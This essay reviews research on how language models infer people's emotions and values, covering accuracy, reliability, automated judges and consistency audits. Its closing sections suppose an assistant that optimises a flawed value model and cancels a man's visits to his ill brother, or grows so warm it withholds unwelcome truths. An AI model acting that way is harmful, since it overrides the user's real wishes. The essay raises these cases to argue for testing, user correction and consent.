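The models did better because they found more of the writers' emotions, but their labels were no more reliable than those of people like the writer. Suppose writers marked pride in 100 posts. At these average rates, the models would find it in 50 of them and wrongly mark it in about 82 other posts. People like the writer would find it in 29 and wrongly mark it in about 47 others. An assistant that congratulates people whenever it detects pride would often be wrong, whether it detected pride as well as the models or as well as people like the writer.

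People like the writer recognised grief, sadness and curiosity at least as well as the models did. Everyone had trouble with relief, the feeling that revealed most about Deniz. Telling the models the writer's age, gender and race improved their labels only slightly.

The writers' own labels are also an imperfect standard. Li, Zhou and colleagues asked writers what their posts expressed, and some of the posts were months old. A man who posted a cheerful holiday photo on a miserable day could correctly label it joyful. The study therefore shows how well readers recognise what a writer meant to express, which may differ from what the writer felt.

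All the models in these three studies were released before 2025. Newer ones may read emotions better, but they still wouldn't recover a feeling that the writer left out of the post.

### Predicting real gambles

Decisions are easier to score than feelings, because people either took an option or didn't. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) used 9,831 problems in which people had chosen between two gambles. One problem might offer $5 for certain or a 60% chance of $10. The second option is worth $6 on average, so someone who always maximised expected value would take it, but many people prefer the certain $5.

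The researchers described the gambles to five language models and asked what a person would choose. They compared the models' predictions with people's actual choices and with expected value.

| Choices or predictions | Correlation with expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.48 | – |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o, answering immediately | 0.28 | 0.48 |

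When GPT-4o reasoned first, it mostly predicted that people would do the arithmetic. These predictions were more accurate on this measure than its immediate answers, but they greatly overestimated how often people would do it. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were less rational and closer to the human participants' actual choices.

Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences. They described 47 choices between sets of sweets and had the models rank them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. Picking that sweet over two others, for instance, is better evidence than picking it when nothing else is on offer. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking from an earlier experiment. When the items were electric shocks, the correlation was 0.87.

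People's rankings in that experiment also fitted the assumption that others choose rationally. The models therefore seem to have learned how people interpret each other's choices, including the tendency to overestimate how rational those choices are. GPT-4o would have looked almost perfect to a developer who checked it only against people's judgements of others.

Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to predict the gambles, and people might not have done any better. They cite a 2006 study in which David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich found that people expect others to be closer to neutral about risk than they really are.

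The assumption matters when a system infers values from behaviour. Suppose Marta resigns an hour after hearing about the promotion and regrets it by the weekend. A system that assumes she weighed her options will mistake a lapse for a preference, as with the dieter and the cake, and conclude that she cared little about her work or her salary.

The part feelings play in the gambles themselves is less clear. Someone may take the certain $5 because they dread the disappointment of losing, or because they have misjudged what a 60% chance is worth. The experiment shows that the models miss part of how people choose, but that part may not be emotional.

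### Frightened and angry language models

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (January 2026) tried to get language models to make emotional decisions and compared the results with published findings about people. In one method, they described a feeling in the prompt and told the model to simulate it. In the other, they added a pattern associated with an emotion, such as fear or anger, to the model's internal activity while it worked. They did most of the detailed analysis with Qwen3-4B, a small model that can reason before it answers.

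For gambles, they estimated how the model's choices depended on the money at stake:

P(gamble) = σ(τ · ΔEV + b)

ΔEV is how much more the gamble is worth on average than the certain option, τ is how much the model responds to that difference, and b is its general inclination to gamble. As a hypothetical example, if τ is 1 and b is 0, the model chooses a gamble worth $5 more than the certain option 99% of the time and one worth $2 more 88% of the time. If mild fear lowered b to −3, the model would still choose the first gamble 88% of the time, but the second only 27% of the time.

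With no emotion added, Qwen3 followed expected value closely. The two methods of adding emotion had different effects, and only some of those effects matched the results of earlier experiments on people.

| Feeling and task | Reported effect in people | When the prompt described the feeling | When the researchers changed internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear, gambling with known odds | Less gambling | Almost no gambling, however good the odds | Less gambling, but still more when it paid better |
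| Sadness, choosing between known and unknown odds | Less avoidance of unknown odds | Slightly more avoidance | Less avoidance |
| Anger, deciding how much help to give people on welfare | Less help | No consistent change | More help |

Changing the model's internal activity produced more lifelike patterns than prompting did, but the effects were smaller and less reliable. With the prompts, the model tended to reason calmly about how a frightened person ought to act and then follow that rule. This suggests that it has a simplified idea of fear, in which frightened people avoid every risk. If it used the same idea to predict Marta's choice, it might expect her anxiety to make her turn down even an excellent job elsewhere.

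That last step is speculative, because the researchers measured the model's own choices and didn't ask it to predict anyone else's. A system could imitate a frightened person poorly and still predict accurately what frightened people usually do.

The comparison also depends on whether the published findings about people are right. Both methods made the model condemn moral violations more harshly when the added emotion was disgust. Tak and colleagues compare this with reports of the same effect in people, but note that its size and reliability are disputed. The larger replications found that unrelated disgust has little or no effect on people's moral judgements, so the model may have reproduced an effect that psychologists once reported but that people don't generally show.

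Some of Qwen3's unemotional choices also differed from people's. People usually ask more to give up an object than they would pay to get it, but Qwen3 gave lower prices for selling than for buying. It also showed little sign of the usual human tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

### Beating people at the Iowa gambling task

Bechara and Damasio used the Iowa gambling task to argue that people need bodily warnings to choose well. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a reworded version of the task to 120 people and five language models, including o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. All five models chose the profitable decks more often than people did.

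A system without a body can therefore solve the task, at least if it gets a written record of its earlier choices and their results before every turn. People saw the result of each round and their running total. The system's success doesn't show whether people rely on bodily warnings when they play, since two players can reach the same score in different ways.

By the end, people divided their choices about equally between the two profitable decks, while every model preferred one of them. Some models favoured the deck with rarer but larger penalties, and others favoured the deck with small, frequent ones.

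A betting game with another 120 people showed a larger difference. Players saw ten boxes, some red and some blue, guessed which colour hid a coin, and staked between 5% and 95% of their points on the guess. When the split was 6 to 4, people typically staked about a quarter of their points, and they staked more as the odds improved. The models varied their stakes much less, and o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 staked around 90% whatever the odds.

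Staking as much as possible maximises the average score. With a 60% chance of winning, a player who stakes 95% gains 19% on average (0.6 × 95 − 0.4 × 95), but has a 40% chance of losing nearly everything. The people may have been afraid of that loss, or they may have sensibly preferred to stay in the game. A model that treats their caution as an error would misjudge what they wanted from the game.

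Giving GPT-4o a persona didn't fix the mismatch. The overall patterns stayed much the same when the researchers told it to play someone of a particular age, gender or ethnicity, or someone who liked or disliked risk. The human comparison group came from two universities in Xi'an and had an average age of 19, so older or poorer people might have bet differently.

The evidence is mixed on whether models respond less like people as they get better at reasoning. In a January 2026 working paper, Bini, Cong and colleagues gave several families of language models a large set of experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models answered more like people when the task concerned preferences, but often gave rational answers when it concerned beliefs. This complicates the finding of Liu and colleagues, who used models from 2024, but doesn't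 overturn it, because Bini and colleagues studied how models themselves respond. Updating the earlier finding would require asking current models to predict the same people's gambles, and then the choices of people who were frightened or angry when they made them.

### Emotion concepts inside a language model

Researchers can also look for emotions in a model's internal activity. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) describes a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported 171 internal representations of emotion concepts, such as curiosity, frustration and desperation. The representations tracked how positive or negative a conversation was and influenced what the model wrote.

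The Anthropic researchers call these "functional emotions", meaning states that work like emotions, and don't claim that Claude feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* disputes even the claim that they work like emotions. In animals and people, emotions reorganise attention, change the speed of decisions and alter motivation. The paper argues that Claude's representations affect its output without having these effects.

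That dispute is about the system's own states, but for modelling people, the important question is whose emotion a representation stands for. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that a model can represent fear while attributing it to a fictional character, a user or the persona it is playing. Human writing shows how fear, anger and shame relate to each other, so a model trained to predict text would probably learn these relations whether or not it had any emotions. Finding that a representation of fear influences the output doesn't show that the fear is the model's own, since a model would also use its concept of fear to predict what a frightened character says next. This also applies to Tak and colleagues' experiments with internal activity.

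The Anthropic result is still useful evidence about how AI systems model people. A system that couldn't distinguish desperation from frustration would be unlikely to work out what either one reveals about a user. But a system can have these concepts and still apply them incorrectly or to the wrong person.

Suppose Marta writes, "I'm fine about the job, honestly. Deniz is relieved, but my mother can't stop crying." If the model's representation of sadness is active, a researcher can't tell from this alone whether the model attributes the sadness to Marta or to her mother. One test would be to strengthen the representation and see whose feelings the model then describes differently. If it describes Marta as sadder, that is evidence about how the model represents her, but the researcher would still have to ask Marta how she feels to check whether the model is right.

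## How should a value model be tested, and how accurate must it be?

Asking Marta how she feels is one of many ways to check a model of her, and a model can pass some checks and fail others. *Desiderata for a model of human values*, which Sotala wrote before his own theory of values, lists eight things that a model of one person's values should do. The right-hand column gives a possible test for each.

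| Criterion | What the model should do | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Useful for AI safety | Help engineers build systems that act in people's interests | Watch how systems built on it behave |
| Psychologically realistic | Avoid predictions that experiments have already refuted | Compare its predictions with what people do |
| Testable | Make clear predictions | Write down in advance what would count against it |
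| Functional | Explain how values drive behaviour | Simulate agents with these values and see how they act |
| Integrated with existing theories | Fit what psychology, neuroscience and economics have found | Ask experts in those fields |
| Suited to inner conflict | Represent desires that people wish they didn't have | Ask people which of their desires they would give up |
| Suited to change | Predict how someone's values will develop | Make a forecast, wait, and ask the person again |
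| Suited to new situations | Extend existing values to questions they don't yet settle | Put new dilemmas to both the model and the person |

A value model can be scored on realism, inner conflict, change and new situations, because a model that covers these makes predictions that turn out right or wrong. Its fit with existing theories is a matter of judgement. The other criteria all serve usefulness, which can be observed only in the behaviour of systems that rely on the model.

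Sotala tried his list on a 2015 proposal by Sezener, in which a machine looks for the program most likely to be producing a person's rewards, given everything the person has done. Sotala counts the proposal's equation for that probability as useful, even though no computer could solve it exactly. But the proposal failed most of the list. He found it too general to test, and its single, unchanging reward function left no obvious room for values that conflict or change.

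Sotala also hopes a model that predicts change could warn people about choices they will come to regret, even if they approve of them now. Researchers could test this by recording the warnings and keeping them secret for a year, since a warning could itself cause regret. If the model works, the people it flagged should regret their choices more often than people it did not flag.

### What psychologists would check

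Psychologists who design questionnaires also evaluate the scores themselves, starting with reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than noise.

Suppose scores for tradition have a standard deviation of 1 and a reliability of 0.72. The noise in one person's score has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.72), or about 0.53, so the person's true score could be a full point higher or lower. The average for 400 people is uncertain by only about 0.1. The same questionnaire can therefore be accurate enough for comparing two towns but too noisy for advising one resident. Ellis (2012), in *A standard for test reliability in group research*, notes that several experts recommend different reliability standards for these two purposes. He calculates that even a test with a reliability of 0.10 could detect a large difference between two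 groups, although it would need 388 participants instead of 42.

Adding questions makes a score more reliable. The 21-item Portrait Values Questionnaire would need about 14 portraits per value, instead of two, to raise its average alpha from .57 to .90, according to a standard formula that Ellis gives. This assumes the new portraits are as good as the old ones.

A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing, so psychologists also check construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its name suggests. Ellis describes a test in which half the questions measure one trait and half measure an unrelated one. Its alpha is .35 with four questions and .80 with 20, although the questions have no more in common. A high alpha for "tradition" is therefore weak evidence that the questions all measure tradition. A better test is whether the model's tradition scores follow people's own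 tradition scores more closely than they follow people's scores for conformity or security.

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives 200 predictions a probability of 90%, about 180 of them should come true. If only 140 do, the 70% accuracy might be fine for some purposes, but an assistant that relied on the stated 90% would act in many cases where it should have asked. Calibration isn't enough by itself. If 60% of people would accept an offer, a model that gives everyone a 60% chance of accepting is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish the people who would accept from those who wouldn't.

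A good average can also hide poor results for a minority. If a model is right 80% of the time about nine-tenths of its users and 50% of the time about the rest, its overall accuracy is 77%. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, found a similar gap when they used 152 Americans' scores on a values questionnaire to adapt a language model's advice about dilemmas. Another model rated which values the advice expressed. With the best method, these ratings had an average correlation of 0.52 with the users' profiles, but the average ranged from 0.41 to 0.61 depending on which value a user put first. The match tended to be poorest for people who prioritized power, achievement or wealth. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that a model trained to be caring and cautious is harder to steer towards those priorities.

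### The noise ceiling

People's inconsistency limits how accurately any model can predict their answers. On one of the kidney choices, participants departed from their usual answer 14% of the time. A model that always predicted the usual answer would therefore be right 86% of the time. Unless a model can also predict when people will depart from their usual answer, 86% is the noise ceiling, the highest score it can be expected to reach. A model that already scores 83% has little room to improve.

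This ceiling is higher than her 76% agreement with herself, so the perfect model would have a normalised accuracy of 1.13.

For correlations, the ceiling depends on the reliability of both sets of scores:

r_observed = r_true × √(rel₁ · rel₂)

Here r_true is the correlation that researchers would find if neither measure had any noise. Rearranging the formula gives the correction for unreliable measures, which Charles Spearman introduced more than a century ago:

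r_true = r_observed / √(rel₁ · rel₂)

In Yun and colleagues' study of casual chats, participants' questionnaire scores had a typical reliability of 0.72, the model's scores had a reliability of 0.78, and the two sets correlated at about 0.58. With those reliabilities, even a model with no systematic errors could be expected to reach a correlation of only 0.75, the square root of 0.72 × 0.78. Dividing 0.58 by 0.75 gives a corrected correlation of about 0.77.

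That figure is only an illustration. The formula is meant for an ordinary correlation between two particular measures, but the 0.58 is an overall rank correlation and the reliabilities are medians across 19 values. The study also had only 20 participants.

Even with better data, 0.77 would overstate how useful the model is, because it corrects for noise in the model's own scores, which still affects anyone who uses them. Correcting only for noise in the questionnaire, which the model doesn't cause, gives 0.58 / √0.72, or about 0.68. This is a fairer estimate of how closely the model's scores follow what the questionnaire is meant to measure.

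### When the correction misleads

The reliabilities in this example are alphas, and Ellis warns that alpha usually underestimates reliability. Dividing by a number that is too small makes the corrected correlation too large. If the true reliabilities were 0.85 and 0.90, the corrected figure would be 0.66 instead of 0.77.

The correction is also unstable when measures are very noisy. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize*, simulated reaction-time tests of self-control with a true correlation of 0.80 and a realistic amount of noise. The corrected correlations ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and about 10% were above 1, which is impossible for a real correlation. Questionnaires about values are usually less noisy than these tests, but a corrected figure should still be reported with a range.

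Spearman's formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. Related errors can make a correlation too high, and *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* gives separate formulas for them. For example, people who like to seem generous may exaggerate their generosity both in their chats and on the questionnaire. The model's results then match the questionnaire partly because both reflect the same exaggeration, and Spearman's formula would raise the correlation even further.

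A model can also make consistent mistakes, which no correction for noise would reveal. If it treats silence as a lack of interest, as Yun and colleagues' model did, it may give similarly low ratings to all three portraits for a value that never came up. Its alpha would then be high even though its answers were wrong.

### Who should decide whether the model is right?

All these calculations treat someone's answers as the standard. The person whose values the model describes is the obvious choice, but can give more than one answer. One woman in Yun and colleagues' study rated caring for nature 5 out of 6, while the model gave it a 2. She said she cared a lot but wasn't doing much about it, and thought the difference was fair. Her own rating is the better standard for what matters to her, though the model's might better predict what she does.

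People's approval of a model's answers should also be compared with a baseline. Yun and colleagues asked participants to rate answers that a model had written in their voice. Answers based on participants' chats got 77% approval, but answers meant to express the opposite of their values still got 35%, so the 77% is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

A person who has had time to reflect may be a better judge, especially for a model that is supposed to capture what they would want if they were better informed. But people can also talk themselves into a view or be persuaded by a fluent explanation. A tester could distinguish learning from persuasion by showing some participants the model's real reasons for a rating and others equally fluent reasons for a rating chosen at random. If both groups move towards the rating they saw, their new answers are evidence of persuasion. If only the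 participants who saw the real reasons change their minds, and the change lasts for a few weeks, they have probably learned something.

Friends and relatives have seen how a person behaves over many years, including on subjects that never come up in a chat. One participant in Yun and colleagues' study thought a friend's description differs from an AI's summary because the friend has noticed how someone responds to things over more than a month of talking. But relatives guess patients' treatment wishes correctly only about two-thirds of the time, so their guesses make more sense as a baseline for the model to beat than as the standard for judging it.

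Experts are good judges of whether a model has drawn a reasonable conclusion from an interview, but that conclusion could still be false if the person left something out.

The person should have the most say about what they value, since they know their own feelings and reasons, while others have to infer them. The other judges are most useful for explaining disagreements. If a man's questionnaire answer differs from the model's, and his daughter and an expert both agree with the model's answer, it is worth asking him whether he misread the question.

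### When another model is the judge

Having people label the values in a text is slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use a language model instead. That language model is itself a kind of value model and needs the same checks.

Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, tested whether models' advice expresses the values that should guide it according to the models' own answers. Their automatic judge first lists the Schwartz values present in a text, then labels the text as encouraging, discouraging or neutral towards each one. On 240 examples, the kappa between the judge and human labels was about 0.62. The kappa between two people was 0.75 on which values were present and 0.81 on the full set of labels.

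If chance agreement is 50%, a kappa of 0.62 corresponds to 19% disagreement and a kappa of 0.81 to about 10%. At these rates, the judge would disagree with a person about twice as often as two people would disagree with each other.

This matters because the effects being studied are small. Rakshit and colleagues report that GPT-4o's advice matched its stated values slightly less well when it reasoned first (a score of 0.422, down from 0.451). If the judge makes the same mistakes with both kinds of reply, it will usually make a real difference look smaller. If it misreads one kind more often, it could create a difference where there is none. Researchers can't tell from a single kappa which is happening, so they need to check the judge separately on each kind of text they compare.

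Poole and Jahanbakhsh had 51 people check their automatic judge. Each person read ten pieces of advice and rated how strongly each one expressed six values, which produced 3,060 pairs of human and automatic ratings. The correlation was 0.48, which is clearly better than chance but leaves most of the variation in people's ratings unexplained. Part of that unexplained variation is disagreement between people, so no one can say how good the judge is without a noise ceiling, the highest correlation any judge could reach given that disagreement.

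Personalisation also appeared to help less in the human ratings than in the automatic score. Telling the model which two of a user's values to emphasise raised the automatic alignment score from 0.13 to 0.37, but human readers' ratings of those values rose only from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale. The readers also rated values unrelated to the dilemma above 3 on average, so they seem to have seen a little of every value in most replies.

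In another check, 52 people and an automatic judge rated how logical the advice from three systems was. Both ranked the systems in the same order, but the judge rated the most heavily adapted system almost half a point lower than people did, and the ordinary model only 0.13 lower. A developer who relied on the judge would conclude that personalisation damages a model's reasoning more than readers think it does.

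Judges can also be tested on cases with known answers. Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025) did this for *VAL-Bench*, which tests whether language models keep to one position when asked to argue each side of a controversy. They wrote pairs of replies that should score 0 for consistency and others that should score 100. People gave the two sets average scores of 3 and 99, and the automatic judge gave them 8 and 82. The judge easily distinguished the two sets but understated the difference, so it would also tend to understate differences between real systems. Swapping the order of the replies typically changed the scores by about 2 points, and rewording the replies raised the scores by nearly 4.

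### Contradictory answers about the same person

Some of a model's errors can be found without a human judge, by checking whether its answers contradict each other. Suppose a traveller tells an assistant that she wants a quiet room and doesn't mind paying for it. The assistant's language model estimates that she would pay at most $200 for room A and $260 for room B. The hotel charges $150 for A and $180 for B, so A would leave her $50 better off and B would leave her $80 better off. These estimates imply that she prefers B, and that its price could rise by $30 before the two rooms were equally good for her. Suppose the model is then asked directly what price change would make the rooms equally good, and it answers that B would have to be $20 cheaper. That implies she prefers A, so at least one of the model's answers must be wrong.

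In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictions like this in six language models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5. They wrote nine descriptions of what a person wants in a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. For each description, they asked the models how much the person would pay for single items and what price change would make two offers equally attractive. They repeated every question 15 times to average out random variation, then checked whether a single set of dollar values could explain all of a model's average answers.

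None of the six models passed. Five gave answers that no set of values fitted for any of the nine descriptions, and the sixth did so for four. With the best-fitting values, the typical remaining error was 2–6% of the price for flights and apartments and 19–45% for hotel rooms. In 2–13% of comparisons, depending on the model, answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured different offers, so an assistant's recommendation could depend on which kind its designer used.

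If a person's preferences are consistent, at least one of two contradictory answers about what they want must be wrong. But consistent answers aren't necessarily accurate, since a model that valued every room at $100 would never contradict itself and would be useless. The study involved no real travellers, so it can't show which answers were closer to what people want.

People contradict themselves too, as Lichtenstein and Slovic found with bets, so a model that predicted them perfectly could fail the audit. To tell a faithful model from an inaccurate one, researchers would have to ask people the same questions and check whether their answers conflict in the same places as the model's. Ford and colleagues recommend this as the next step.

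Answers can also change with the task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five language models choose between outcomes, either with no particular task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Changing the task had a much larger effect than rewording the question. The models' broad priorities stayed much the same, but their exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region they treated as equal to one life in another, shifted by a factor of about 2.5 at the median. The study measured the models' own preferences, and their descriptions of people may not change as much, but it suggests that a test of stability should vary the task as well as the wording. An assistant might describe the same user differently when planning her holiday than when drafting her complaint to a landlord.

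### How accurate is accurate enough?

The right test and the required accuracy both depend on what happens after a mistake. Yusuf, a hypothetical retired teacher, has an AI assistant that his daughter set up. It could use a model of his values in four ways.

A value model could be used to describe a man's values to his daughter. If it wrongly ranks tradition as what matters most to him, she can ask him about it. A rough profile is acceptable for this use as long as it includes an accurate margin of error.

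The assistant could advise Yusuf, for example by suggesting clubs he might enjoy. A model whose first guess is mediocre can still help by offering several options. In Chetvergov and colleagues' labelling test, allowing three guesses instead of one raised accuracy from 68% to 89%. Yusuf would have to read three suggestions instead of one, and he might join a club he doesn't like because he trusts the assistant, but he could still leave the club.

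Deciding for him requires more. Suppose the assistant can decline an invitation without asking. If Yusuf didn't want to go, this saves him a small effort, worth 1 point. If he did, it costs him 9. Let p be the probability that he doesn't want to go. Declining without asking is worthwhile only if

p × 1 > (1 − p) × 9

so p has to be above 90%. If the mistake cost 99 points, p would have to be above 99%.

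This threshold applies to each decision, not to the model's average accuracy. A model that is right 75% of the time could safely decline the invitations it is 95% sure about and ask Yusuf about the rest. That works only if the model is well calibrated, because an overconfident one would ask too rarely.

When a person can't say what they want, a model should be compared with whoever would otherwise decide for them. If Yusuf were unconscious in hospital, for example, a model that was right about his wishes only 75% of the time might still be more accurate than his relatives.

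### Why a low average error can be dangerous

The last use is optimisation, in which the assistant searches many possible plans for Yusuf's week and carries out the one its value model scores highest.

Suppose there are 1,000 plans, each worth between 0 and 10 to him. For 999 of them, the model's score is off by only 0.1. The remaining plan cancels all his visits to his brother, who is ill, because the model has learned that Yusuf is sad and tired after seeing him. The plan is worth 0 to Yusuf, but the model gives it a 10. The average error across all the plans is

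(999 × 0.1 + 1 × 10) / 1,000 ≈ 0.11

which is excellent on a ten-point scale. If a developer tested the model on 100 plans picked at random, there would be a 90% chance of missing the bad one. But the best of the other plans is worth 9 and scores 9.1 at most, so an assistant that looks for the highest score will choose to cancel the visits.

Fluri and colleagues showed that this is a general problem. A learned reward can have a low average error and still lead to bad behaviour once a system optimises it. The error is averaged over the test cases, but optimisation pushes the system towards the cases with the highest scores, and some of those scores are high because they are wrong.

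A small enough average error would make Yusuf safe. The assistant can prefer a plan worth 0 to one worth 9 only if its scores for the two plans are wrong by at least 9 points in total, which adds at least 0.009 to the average error over 1,000 plans. An average error below 0.009 would therefore prevent this mistake, but with a million plans it would have to be below 0.000009. No fixed level of average accuracy is safe for every problem, and systems that choose among many possible actions need far greater accuracy than those that choose among a few.

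Goodhart's law predicts that optimising an imperfect measure of a goal beyond some critical point worsens performance on the goal itself. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) often found this pattern across a wide range of environments and reward functions. A modest amount of optimisation may therefore help even when the value model is imperfect. For instance, an assistant that makes its replies a little warmer may please Yusuf, but one that makes them as warm as possible may never tell him anything unwelcome.

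Developers should therefore test the plans that the optimising system ranks highest, as well as a random sample. Yusuf would notice within seconds that the top-ranked plan leaves out his brother. After correcting that score, the developers would have to check the new top-ranked plan, because the search could lead to a different mistake.

### The case for using a rough model

Few systems could use a value model if all of them had to meet the accuracy standard for optimisation. Some people would consider this requirement too strict, because a system that allows for errors in a rough model can behave more safely than one that treats a better model as exact.

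One way to do this is to keep several possible models and prefer actions that don't score badly on any of them. Karwowski and colleagues derive a training method that maximises the worst-case reward when the true reward is uncertain. Suppose a second model of Yusuf's values, based on different evidence, gives the plan without his brother a 0 and the best ordinary plan an 8.8. The worst scores for the two plans are then 0 and 8.8, so the assistant chooses the ordinary one. This method fails if both models learned the same mistake from the same messages. It can also make an assistant too cautious, since an excellent but unusual plan may get a low score from a model trained on little evidence about such plans.

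A system can also be less accurate if its user can correct it. If Yusuf sees each plan before it takes effect and can cancel it, a mistake takes up some of his attention but doesn't make him miss a visit to his brother. Many people would accept a few wrong suggestions a day if they could cancel them this way. But correction works only if he notices the mistake and trusts his own view of it. A fluent explanation can weaken that trust, as it did for one participant in Yun and colleagues' study. Reviewing plans also becomes harder as an assistant makes more decisions, so this protection is weakest for fast, large-scale optimisation, where it is most needed.

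Consent can also make a rough model acceptable, because people may reasonably accept errors for convenience. Poole and Jahanbakhsh hold that using value profiles responsibly requires informed consent that the person can withdraw. For his consent to be informed, Yusuf would need to know roughly how often the model is wrong about people like him and which decisions the model affects.

Even an accurate value model needs the person's consent. Poole and Jahanbakhsh point out that advice suited to someone's values is also likely to be more persuasive to them, so a company could use a profile of those values to manipulate them. In Yun and colleagues' study, 17 of the 20 participants worried about companies building such profiles. Participants often wanted an accurate picture of themselves for their own reflection, while choosing carefully which parts other people could see.

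Some people may also object to being predicted at all. A commenter on *Desiderata for a model of human values* imagined a simulated person whose overseer could foresee that person's choice. The commenter argued that even if the overseer changed nothing, knowing the outcome would turn the person's free choice into something the overseer had decided to allow. Sotala agreed that human values often refer to things like this, which are hard to define as facts about the outside world. For someone who values free choice in this sense, a more accurate model could be worse than a rough one.
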